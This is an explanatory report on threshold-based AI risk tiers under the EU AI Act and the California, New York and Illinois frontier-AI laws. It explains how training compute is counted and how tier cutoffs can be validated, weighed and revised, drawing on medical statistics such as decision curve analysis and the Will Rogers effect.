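# Validating AI risk tiers before and after their cutoffs change

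## What are threshold-based AI risk tiers?

A threshold-based AI risk tier is a category of AI systems that a law or company policy treats alike because its drafters think those systems carry similar risk. A system belongs to the tier when a measured value passes a set level. Its developer then takes on duties that developers of other systems do not have, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents to a government office. The European Union and three US states have written such tiers into law, and several AI developers use their own. Lawmakers expect to revise the levels as the technology changes. This report examines whether systems inside a tier carry more risk than systems outside it, and how changing the level affects the tier and any statistics about it.

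Every threshold-based tier has three parts. The tier variable is the measured quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The cutoff is the value at which one tier ends and the next begins. The duties are what developers beyond the cutoff must do. Doctors use the same approach for high blood pressure when they take a reading, compare it with a cutoff, and treat patients who exceed it. A tier can fail because its variable has little to do with harm, in which case no cutoff will work, or because the variable is sound but the cutoff is badly placed.

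### Training compute as a tier variable

The legal tiers are mostly based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Outsiders can check it without access to proprietary information. And since compute costs money, a cutoff mainly affects the companies with the most resources.

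For most language models a short formula gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs about a tenth of the compute of a model that uses all 400 billion on the same text.

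Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count of the operations gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more. The difference doesn't change which side of the cutoff the model falls on, because both figures are roughly four times the 10^25 FLOP set in the EU's 2024 AI Act.

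Near a cutoff, measurement error can decide the tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer who reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the cutoff, and one who reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 0.98 × 10^25, which is under it. Developers may also estimate compute from hardware records, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, it used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

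Developers also need to know which computation to count. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a large "parent" model when a developer uses it to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model's official figure can therefore leave out much of the computation behind its abilities. If the Commission changed this counting rule, some models would cross the cutoff even if it stayed at 10^25.

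### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) and heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act sets no compute cutoff for the lower tier, so the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines. It will usually treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission changed its first proposed cutoff after a public consultation because it had decided that several of the smaller models behind that proposal were non-commercial research projects, and so poor examples of what the Act should cover.

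The EU AI Act itself sets the compute threshold for its upper tier, which covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack.

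The presumption allows exceptions on both sides of the cutoff. A provider whose model passes the cutoff must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue then that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite safeguards it has added, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risks they address. Below the cutoff, the Commission may add a model to the tier if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Anyone who tests this tier must therefore choose between testing the 10^25 cutoff and testing the list of models that results from the Commission's exceptions.

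Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the cutoff, and add benchmarks and other indicators, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require the EU to pass the whole statute again. The stated purpose of this power is to keep the cutoff in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. Some such power is necessary because the Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, while the compute cutoff stays the same until someone amends it. A model that was among the best in 2024 can fall far behind by 2026 and still exceed the 10^25 FLOP cutoff.

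The standard for judging the cutoff is in Recital 111 of the EU AI Act. Recitals give the reasons for a law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties by themselves. In this one, the legislators call training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say that thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk".

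Researchers can test this standard by comparing a predictor with a separate measurement of what it should predict. For capabilities, they can compare the test scores of models above and below the cutoff. For systemic risk, they would need records of harm, or of something close to harm. Erben and colleagues regard the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood, so a cutoff could predict capabilities well without predicting risk. The recital also contains no figure for how strong a "strong" predictor has to be, so researchers would have to choose one before looking at the data.

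### The US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has two cutoffs. The enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. Its developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by outcome, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

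The revenue cutoff measures the company, not the model, so two companies with revenues of $400 million and $600 million could train identical models and have different duties. California's legislators explained in the law's findings that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that models from these smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

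New York adopted the same pair of cutoffs after amending its law. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the spending cutoff with the $500 million revenue cutoff before the law took effect. A start-up with ample funding but little revenue could have been in the upper tier under the first version and outside it under the second.

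Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two cutoffs and adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. The laws differ more in how officials can change the cutoffs.

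| Law | Cutoffs | Duties begin | How the cutoffs can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk tier) | 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027; the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027 | A state office may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028; the legislature decides |
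| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | A state agency may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029; the legislature decides |

California's review is the most detailed of the state reviews. The Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can know its status before training, how simple that status is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider stakeholders' views and similar thresholds elsewhere. The department must look at recent evidence and the scientific literature in general terms, but it is not specifically required to consider how well the cutoff predicts catastrophic incidents.

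### Developers' capability tiers

All three state laws also require large frontier developers to define their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Here the tier variable is what a model can do in tests. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" level, it also commits to safeguards during development.

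A cutoff of this kind is a description in words, so two assessors with the same test results can disagree about whether a model fits it. The developer can also rewrite it without waiting for a legislature, though under AGORA's text of the California law, a large frontier developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### What a cutoff is for

Whether a cutoff is good depends on which of at least three possible purposes it is meant to serve. The most ambitious is to predict harm. Models above such a cutoff should cause harm more often than models below it, or cause worse harm, and the only adequate test is to record the harm each group causes.

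A cutoff can also be used to select models for closer testing, without assuming that all of them are dangerous. The main worry is then that a dangerous model will fall below the cutoff, and regulators can discover such models only if they also test a sample from below it. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute cutoffs this way, to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it.

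A cutoff can also keep the regulator's workload manageable, since an office with a small staff can examine only so many models thoroughly. Checking whether it does requires a count of the models above the cutoff and a forecast of how that count will grow, but no data on harm.

In a hypothetical case, 60 models lie above a cutoff, three of them have a dangerous capability, and no model below the cutoff has one. The cutoff catches every dangerous model, but a regulator with staff for 15 examinations a year could not examine all 60 in that time. Raising the cutoff until only 15 models remain above it would solve the staffing problem but might leave one of the three dangerous models below it. The example does not show whether either cutoff predicts harm, because a model can have a dangerous capability without causing injury or loss.

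Different purposes can also call for opposite revisions. Erben and colleagues point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute cutoff, while limited staff is a reason to raise it. Their own proposal to raise the EU figure to 10^26 FLOP relies heavily on the number of models a regulator can handle. That argument concerns workload, so it cannot by itself satisfy Recital 111, which commits the EU to a predictive cutoff. California's review has a different aim. The Department of Technology must keep the definition of a frontier model tied to "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which it could do even if frontier models turned out to cause no more harm than less advanced ones.

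## What would show that a risk tier is valid?

A risk tier is valid as a predictor if the predicted outcome occurs among its systems about as often as the tier implies, and more often than among systems in the tier below. Medical statisticians have well-developed methods for checking this, because doctors sort patients by blood pressure, tumor size and predicted risk and can later find out who fell ill. The arithmetic works equally well for AI systems, but the medical results don't carry over, since a cutoff that works for tumor size is no evidence that one works for training compute.

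### Four tests of a tier system

Harmful outcomes should be more common in each higher tier. Suppose 1 percent of low-tier systems cause a serious incident within a year, compared with 3 percent in the middle tier and 2 percent in the top tier. Either the upper two tiers are in the wrong order, or there have been too few incidents to tell.

The tiers should also be well separated. If three tiers have incident rates of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, they are in the right order, but a regulator would gain little by imposing heavier duties on the top tier. In statistics, discrimination means how well a tier or score ranks events (cases in which the outcome occurred) above non-events.

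Systems within a tier should carry similar risks. A tier with an average risk of 10 percent could consist of systems that each carry a risk of about 10 percent, or of nine nearly harmless systems for every one that is almost certain to cause harm. In the second case, a uniform duty is too heavy for most systems and may be too light for the rest. Researchers can check for such a mix by splitting the tier by something other than the variable that defines it, such as how companies use the systems, and comparing the groups' incident rates.

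Finally, the stated risk should match the observed risk, a property called calibration. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. If a model predicts a 20 percent risk of remaining tumor for a group of these men, surgeons should find tumor in about 20 of every 100. The EU and US tiers have no such percentage, so nobody can test their calibration directly. A researcher could measure the incident rate among past systems in a tier, use it as the tier's predicted risk, and check whether later systems match it.

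A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If someone halves every risk that a well-calibrated model predicts, the ranking stays the same but the predictions become too low. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a milder case involving two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. The model that ranked patients better was also somewhat miscalibrated, so doctors could not choose between the models on discrimination or calibration alone.

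### Measuring a single cutoff

In an invented group of 100 AI systems, 10 turn out to be harmful. A regulator applies one cutoff, and 17 systems are above it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Below the cutoff | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The eight harmful systems above the cutoff are true positives, and the nine harmless ones are false positives, or false alarms. Below the cutoff are two false negatives, or misses, and 81 true negatives. Three common measures come straight from these counts:

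sensitivity = true positives ÷ all harmful systems = 8 ÷ 10 = 80 percent

specificity = true negatives ÷ all harmless systems = 81 ÷ 90 = 90 percent

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ all systems above the cutoff = 8 ÷ 17 = 47 percent

Positive predictive value is the outcome rate in the upper tier. The rate in the lower tier is 2 ÷ 83, or 2.4 percent, so the tiers in this invented system are in the right order and far apart.

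The C-statistic (C for concordance) puts discrimination into one number. To calculate it, pair every harmful system with every harmless one and count how often the harmful system ranks higher, with ties counting as half:

C = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 10 harmful systems with each of the 90 harmless ones gives 900 pairs. In 8 × 81 = 648 of them, the harmful system is above the cutoff and the harmless one is below. In another 234, both systems are in the same tier, so the pair is a tie and counts as half. C is (648 + 117) ÷ 900, or 0.85. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a single cutoff, C is always the average of sensitivity and specificity.

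For a score with many possible cutoffs, C equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cutoff changes. Many medical papers therefore call it the "area under the curve", or AUC. Steyerberg and colleagues note that C depends only on rank order, so it cannot show whether predictions are all too high or all too low.

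Now suppose the regulator applies the same cutoff where harmful systems are rarer, and the cutoff's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 10 of 1,000 systems are harmful, the cutoff still catches eight of them. But it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 harmless systems, or 99.

| Share of systems that are harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Harm rate below the cutoff |
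|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 80% | 90% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 percent | 80% | 90% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30 percent | 80% | 90% | 77% | 8.7% |

Positive predictive value changes with the proportion of harmful systems because it is calculated from both harmful and harmless ones. Sensitivity depends only on the harmful systems and specificity only on the harmless ones. If serious AI incidents are rare, most systems in an upper tier will be false alarms even when the tier variable is good. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't show by itself that the variable is poor. Two countries could also report very different values for the same cutoff if harmful systems are more common in one of them.

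A cutoff's sensitivity and specificity can also change. They stay the same only while harmful and harmless systems each remain as likely to exceed it as before. If developers of harmless systems start using more training compute, more of those systems will exceed a compute cutoff, and its specificity will fall.

### What is lost by cutting a scale into tiers

The invented cutoff has a C-statistic of 0.85, but the variable behind it might rank systems much better. Suppose the eight harmful systems in the upper tier have the eight highest scores, and the two missed systems have the two highest scores in the lower tier. The full scores then rank every pair correctly except the 18 that match a missed system with a false alarm. That gives a C of 882 ÷ 900, or 0.98, which falls to 0.85 only because the cutoff replaces the scores with two labels.

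*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes several problems with splitting a continuous variable into two groups in medical research. Most directly, the split loses information. Splitting at the median reduces a study's power to detect a link with the outcome by as much as throwing away a third of the data would. With only two groups, a researcher also can't see whether risk climbs steadily or levels off. And people just either side of the cutoff look very different even though they are very similar. In data on patients with a liver disease, a model that used the full range of bilirubin, a substance measured in the blood, explained 31 percent more of the variation than one that split bilirubin at the median.

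AI cutoffs may lose even more information than a median split, since legislators set them high to single out the most advanced models. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites the statistician Jacob Cohen's finding that cutting a variable in two weakens its measured correlation with an outcome, and that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. Cohen's result assumes a bell-shaped distribution, so the size of the loss may differ for training compute.

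More tiers reduce the problem. With four or five groups the loss can be quite small, according to Altman and Royston, though they would rather not group the data at all. A regulator has to group, because a duty either applies to a company or it doesn't. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a set of guidelines for cancer research, makes the same distinction between decisions, which may require categories, and statistical analysis, which does not. Anyone who wants to validate an AI tier should therefore record each model's actual compute or test score as well as its tier, so they can see whether a weak result comes from the variable or from the cutoff.

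### Why the best-fitting cutoff disappoints

One way to choose a cutoff is to try every value on a set of systems with known outcomes and keep the one that best separates harmful systems from harmless ones. Cancer researchers have often done this with tumor markers, which are substances or cell features that might predict how a patient will fare. They try each observed value of the marker as a cutoff, compare survival in the two groups it creates, and keep the cutoff with the lowest P-value. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the marker had no link to survival. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the P-value is below 0.05, which should happen in only 5 percent of tests of markers with no such link.

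*Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) warned against this "minimum P-value" method. Each cutoff tried is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance, and the method keeps only the result with the smallest P-value. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) put the resulting false-positive rate at about 40 percent instead of 5 percent. After correcting for this, a reported P-value of 0.002 becomes about 0.05.

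Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the effect with data from 109 breast cancer patients. They used the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumor cells that are copying their DNA. The best-fitting cutoff was 10.7 percent. Patients above it appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of a recurrence, another cancer or death, with a P-value of 0.007. Correcting for the search for that cutoff raised the P-value to 0.123, which is not significant.

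They then shuffled the marker values among the patients, which removed any real link with survival, and searched for the best cutoff again. They did this 100 times and got 44 "significant" results. The correction reduced that number to five, as it should. None of the 100 uncorrected estimates was close to zero, although the true effect was zero. So searching for the best cutoff exaggerates the size of an effect as well as its certainty.

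A cutoff chosen this way also tends to move when someone repeats the search on other data. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* reports a search for the best cutoff for one gene's activity in three groups of brain cancer patients. The best cutoff was at the 25th percentile in one group, near the median in another and at the 67th percentile in the third. High activity appeared protective in one group and harmful in the other two. The lowest P-value, 0.0041, rose to 0.094 after correction, and an analysis that used the full range of values found no association.

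The safest remedy is to fix the cutoff before looking at the outcomes, as *Categorising continuous variables* (Altman, 1991) recommended. Altman and Royston prefer a round number or a cutoff from earlier studies to a search for the most convincing result. By this standard, 10^25 FLOP is crude but has the advantage that a power of ten is hard to overfit. The danger of overfitting is greater when officials revise a cutoff with a short list of known incidents in front of them. With a handful of harmful models and dozens of candidate cutoffs for compute, users or test scores, at least one cutoff will probably look excellent by chance.

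### Internal, external and temporal validation

Researchers guard against overfitting by testing a rule on cases that they did not use to make it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give an example of overfitting in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. A prediction model built from 20 variables of random numbers, using 500 patients of whom 50 have the outcome, will typically have a C-statistic of about 0.70 on those same patients, although it would do no better than chance on new ones.

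Internal validation estimates how well a rule would work on new cases from the same population. The simplest method is to develop the rule on one part of the data and test it on the rest, but this leaves fewer cases for each step. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, often 10, develop the rule on all but one and test it on the one left out, repeating this until they have tested on every part. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data, with some cases appearing more than once, and redo the whole development process on each. They then test each new rule on the original data, and the average drop in performance estimates how much the first result was inflated. With either method, researchers must repeat the search for a cutoff each time. If they find the cutoff on all the data and cross-validate only the final comparison, the result will still be inflated.

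External validation uses cases from a different setting, such as another hospital or country. It is harder to pass because the new population may differ in ways that couldn't be seen in the original data. A compute cutoff that sorts chatbots well might do badly with models trained on DNA sequences, which could pose biological risks with much less compute. Steyerberg and colleagues report that when researchers test a model on new data, its predictions are often too high or too low overall. The predictions may also be too extreme, with high risks overstated and low ones understated, which is a sign of overfitting.

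Temporal validation tests a cutoff on later cases from the same setting. For the EU's 10^25 FLOP cutoff, those would be models released after the AI Act became law in 2024. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a compute cutoff could pass every internal check on models from 2023 and 2024 and still be out of date by 2026.

Duties can also change the outcomes that a tier is supposed to predict. Enoki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the model in *Predicting Lifetime Risk of Kidney Failure* on Japanese health records from 1988 to 2003, before doctors widely used the drugs that now slow kidney disease. The records show roughly what happens to patients without those drugs, so the model's predictions could be too high for patients who take them. An AI tier will have the same problem if safety duties work, because incidents in the upper tier will fall and the tier may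 look less dangerous than it would without the duties.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Validation can show how many harmful systems a cutoff misses and how many harmless ones it burdens, but not which mix of errors is preferable, because that depends on how bad each error is. Lowering a cutoff reduces misses but adds false alarms. California's legislators had both errors in mind when they explained their law, but they didn't say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

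Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derived a simple link between this exchange rate and the decision itself. Suppose a system has probability p of being harmful, and a regulator must decide whether to impose duties on it. There are four possible results, each with a value:

- a: the system is harmful and has duties
- b: the system is harmless and has duties
- c: the system is harmful and has no duties
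- d: the system is harmless and has no duties

The expected value of imposing duties is pa + (1 − p)b, and the expected value of not imposing them is pc + (1 − p)d. At some probability, p_t, the two are equal and the regulator has no reason to prefer either:

p_t × a + (1 − p_t) × b = p_t × c + (1 − p_t) × d

Collecting terms gives

(a − c) ÷ (d − b) = (1 − p_t) ÷ p_t

The difference a − c is what the regulator loses by leaving a harmful system without duties, the cost of a miss. The difference d − b is the cost of a false alarm. If M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, then

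p_t = F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold probability is the lowest risk at which duties are worth imposing. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. When risk rises steadily with the tier variable, the best cutoff is the value at which a system's risk equals the threshold. A regulator placing a compute cutoff this way would need to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and would need a calibrated estimate of the risk at each level of compute.

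The harm counted for a miss should include only what acting would have prevented. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease causes 95 units of harm and a detected and treated one still causes 15. An unneeded intervention causes 5, and leaving a healthy person alone causes none. The harm counted for a miss is therefore 80, not 95, and the threshold for intervening is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6 percent. If AI safety duties would prevent little of the harm, the threshold for imposing them should be higher, even when the total harm is enormous.

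The same reasoning leads to a score for a whole cutoff. Compared with imposing no duties on anyone, each true positive gains M and each false positive loses F. Adding these up, then dividing by M and by the number of cases N, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)

The last fraction equals F ÷ M, so it converts false alarms into the same units as true positives. A net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to catching six harmful systems per 100 with no false alarms.

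In the invented example, the original cutoff catches eight harmful systems and raises nine false alarms. Suppose a lower cutoff would catch all 10 harmful systems but raise 30 false alarms. The table compares the net benefit of four options: the original cutoff, the lower cutoff, imposing duties on no systems, and imposing them on all systems.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | No systems | Original cutoff | Lower cutoff | All systems |
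|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.040 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.055 |

When a missed harmful system and a false alarm are equally bad, having no tier is best. When a miss is 5 times as bad, the original cutoff is best, and at 20 times, the lower one is. The two cutoffs are equally good at 10.5 times, because the lower cutoff catches two more harmful systems and adds 21 false alarms. The systems are the same in every row, so more data about them would not settle which cutoff is right.

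The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, has a cost ratio built into it, although some researchers pick the cutoff with the highest index to avoid choosing one. Steyerberg and colleagues explain that the index weights the two errors by the ratio of non-events to events. With 10 harmful systems and 90 harmless ones, a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the people using the index agree. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, tested the index on 4,658 people from a long-running heart study, 30 percent of whom died of coronary disease within 30 years. The index was highest at a predicted risk of 30.6 percent. For decision-makers whose own threshold was far from that figure, using this cutoff was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

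A real rule from prostate surgery shows how much can depend on the ratio. A European group of urologists had suggested leaving the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the bladder, in place in men with low-risk test results. In *Decision curve analysis of the European Society of Urologic Oncology criteria*, Secin, Bianco and colleagues externally validated the rule on 1,406 men. Of the men it classed as safe, 98.6 percent had no cancer in the glands, an excellent result by the usual measures. Yet they concluded that surgeons should not use the rule if leaving cancer behind is at least 75 times as bad as removing healthy glands. They found that figure hard to interpret because nobody knew well enough how much men gain from keeping the glands or lose from untreated cancer. The original cutoff in the invented example has a similar limit. Two harmful systems and 81 harmless ones fall below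 it, so if a miss is more than 40.5 times as bad as a false alarm, imposing duties on every system is better than using that cutoff.

People who disagree about the ratio can still agree on a cutoff. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities, and one option may be best throughout the range that reasonable people would defend. Vickers and colleagues applied this method to 740 men with raised levels of a prostate cancer marker. They judged that most men would want a biopsy once their risk reached between 10 and 40 percent. Across that range, using a model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying all of the men or none.

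Different actions can also justify different cutoffs on the same scale. Enoki and colleagues added patients' ages to a measure of kidney function, with lower totals meaning higher risk. A cutoff of about 115 was useful mainly at low threshold probabilities, which suit closer monitoring. A cutoff of 100 was useful over a much wider range, and the researchers linked it to earlier treatment. A regulator could likewise use a low compute cutoff to decide which models to test and a higher one for expensive duties.

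The formula assumes that all misses are equally harmful and that all false alarms are equally harmful. That is a strong assumption for AI, where one missed system might cause a minor fraud and another a disaster. Researchers can calculate net benefit separately for each kind of harm, but each calculation will then use fewer events.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) raises a different objection. The standard derivation treats the probability of disease and the harm from disease as independent. This fails when the disease is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation then counts the same harm twice. For such cases, the paper proposes treating when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. This version better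 fits an AI tier that aims to prevent future incidents. If a duty does a hundredth as much harm as an incident and prevents a fifth of incidents, it is worth imposing on systems with an incident risk above 5 percent. If it prevented all of them, the threshold would be 1 percent.

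## What changes when a cutoff moves?

Sensitivity, net benefit and the other measures described so far apply to a tier at one moment. When officials revise the tier, those figures can change even if no system has become safer or more dangerous. "The threshold changed" can refer to any of four events, which do not all move the same systems into or out of the tier.

### Four ways a tier can change

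The simplest change is a new cutoff on the same scale. If the EU raised its cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, every model would keep its compute figure and rank. Only models between the two values would change tier, and they would all move down. Anyone with a list of compute figures could identify those models in advance.

A new scale can put the cases in a different order. New York, for example, switched its scale from compute spending to company revenue, which could move developers into the upper tier as well as out of it.

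Doctors also sort cancer patients into tiers, called stages, usually from I to IV, according to the size of the tumor and how far it has spread. They can change the scale by combining the same measurements differently. *Comparison of the TNM9th and 8th editions*, a study of anal cancer, proposes giving the tumor more weight than the lymph nodes, the small glands to which a cancer often spreads first. This would move 194 patients with small tumors and affected nodes from stage IIB to stage I. *Stage migration and survival outcomes in patients with cervical cancer* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 studies of a staging system introduced in 2018, which moved between 18 and 37 percent of early-stage tumors to stage IIIC.

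Officials can also keep the scale and the cutoff but measure the cases differently, as the EU would if it changed its rule for counting the compute behind distilled models. A new measurement can move cases in both directions. *An Updated Review on Imaging and Staging of Anal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. After the scans, 15 percent of patients moved to a higher stage and 15 percent to a lower one. A hospital that tracked only the number of patients in each stage could have seen little change, even though nearly a third of the patients had moved.

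The last possibility is drift, which is not a redefinition because the cases change while the cutoff, scale and measurement stay the same. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^25 at the start. A cutoff of 10^25 would then mark a much higher level of capability than its drafters chose.

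Throat cancer has changed in the opposite direction. A growing share of cases involve the human papillomavirus (HPV), according to *Nodal stage migration and prognosis in anal cancer* (Sekhar, Zwahlen and colleagues, 2017). These tumors spread to the lymph nodes more often than other throat cancers but respond better to radiation. An affected node is therefore a less serious sign than it used to be, even if doctors look for it in the same way.

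Each kind of change calls for different data if researchers want to compare the tiers before and after it.

| Change | Data needed for a fair comparison |
|---|---|
| New cutoff, same scale | Each case's value on the scale, so that researchers can apply both cutoffs |
| New scale | Each case's value on both scales |
| New measurement, same scale | The same cases measured both ways |
| Drift | Outcomes for recent cases as well as old ones |

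One revision can combine several of these changes. If a regulator raises a compute cutoff and changes the counting rules on the same day, comparing the old and new lists of models cannot separate the two effects.

### The Will Rogers effect

Suppose a regulator divides seven AI systems into two tiers by risk score. The scores in the lower tier are 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an average of 2.75. The scores in the upper tier are 6, 8 and 10, with an average of 8.

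The regulator then lowers the cutoff so that the system scoring 5 moves to the upper tier. The lower tier loses its riskiest system, so its average falls to 2. The upper tier gains a system less risky than any it had, so its average falls to 7.25. Both tiers now look safer. If the regulator had instead raised the cutoff so that the system scoring 6 moved down, both averages would have risen.

| | Lower tier | Lower average | Upper tier | Upper average | Total of all scores |
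|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.75 | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 35 |
| Lower cutoff | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 5, 6, 8, 10 | 7.25 | 35 |
| Higher cutoff | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3.4 | 8, 10 | 9 | 35 |

Statisticians call this the Will Rogers effect, after the American comedian who reportedly joked that people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states.

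The effect has a simple condition. Let the lower tier have n systems with an average score of L, and the upper tier k systems with an average of U. If a system with score x moves up, then

new lower average = L − (x − L) ÷ (n − 1)

new upper average = U − (U − x) ÷ (k + 1)

When a system with score x moves up from a tier with average score L to one with average score U, the lower tier's average falls if x is greater than L, and the upper tier's average falls if x is less than U. Both averages therefore fall only when x is between L and U. The same condition makes both rise when a system moves down. If several systems move at once, the condition applies to their average score.

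When the regulator sorts systems directly by risk, a change of cutoff always meets this condition unless all the scores in a tier are the same. The first system to move up has the highest score in its old tier and a lower score than anything in its new one. A regulator could therefore report falling risk in both tiers every time it lowered the cutoff.

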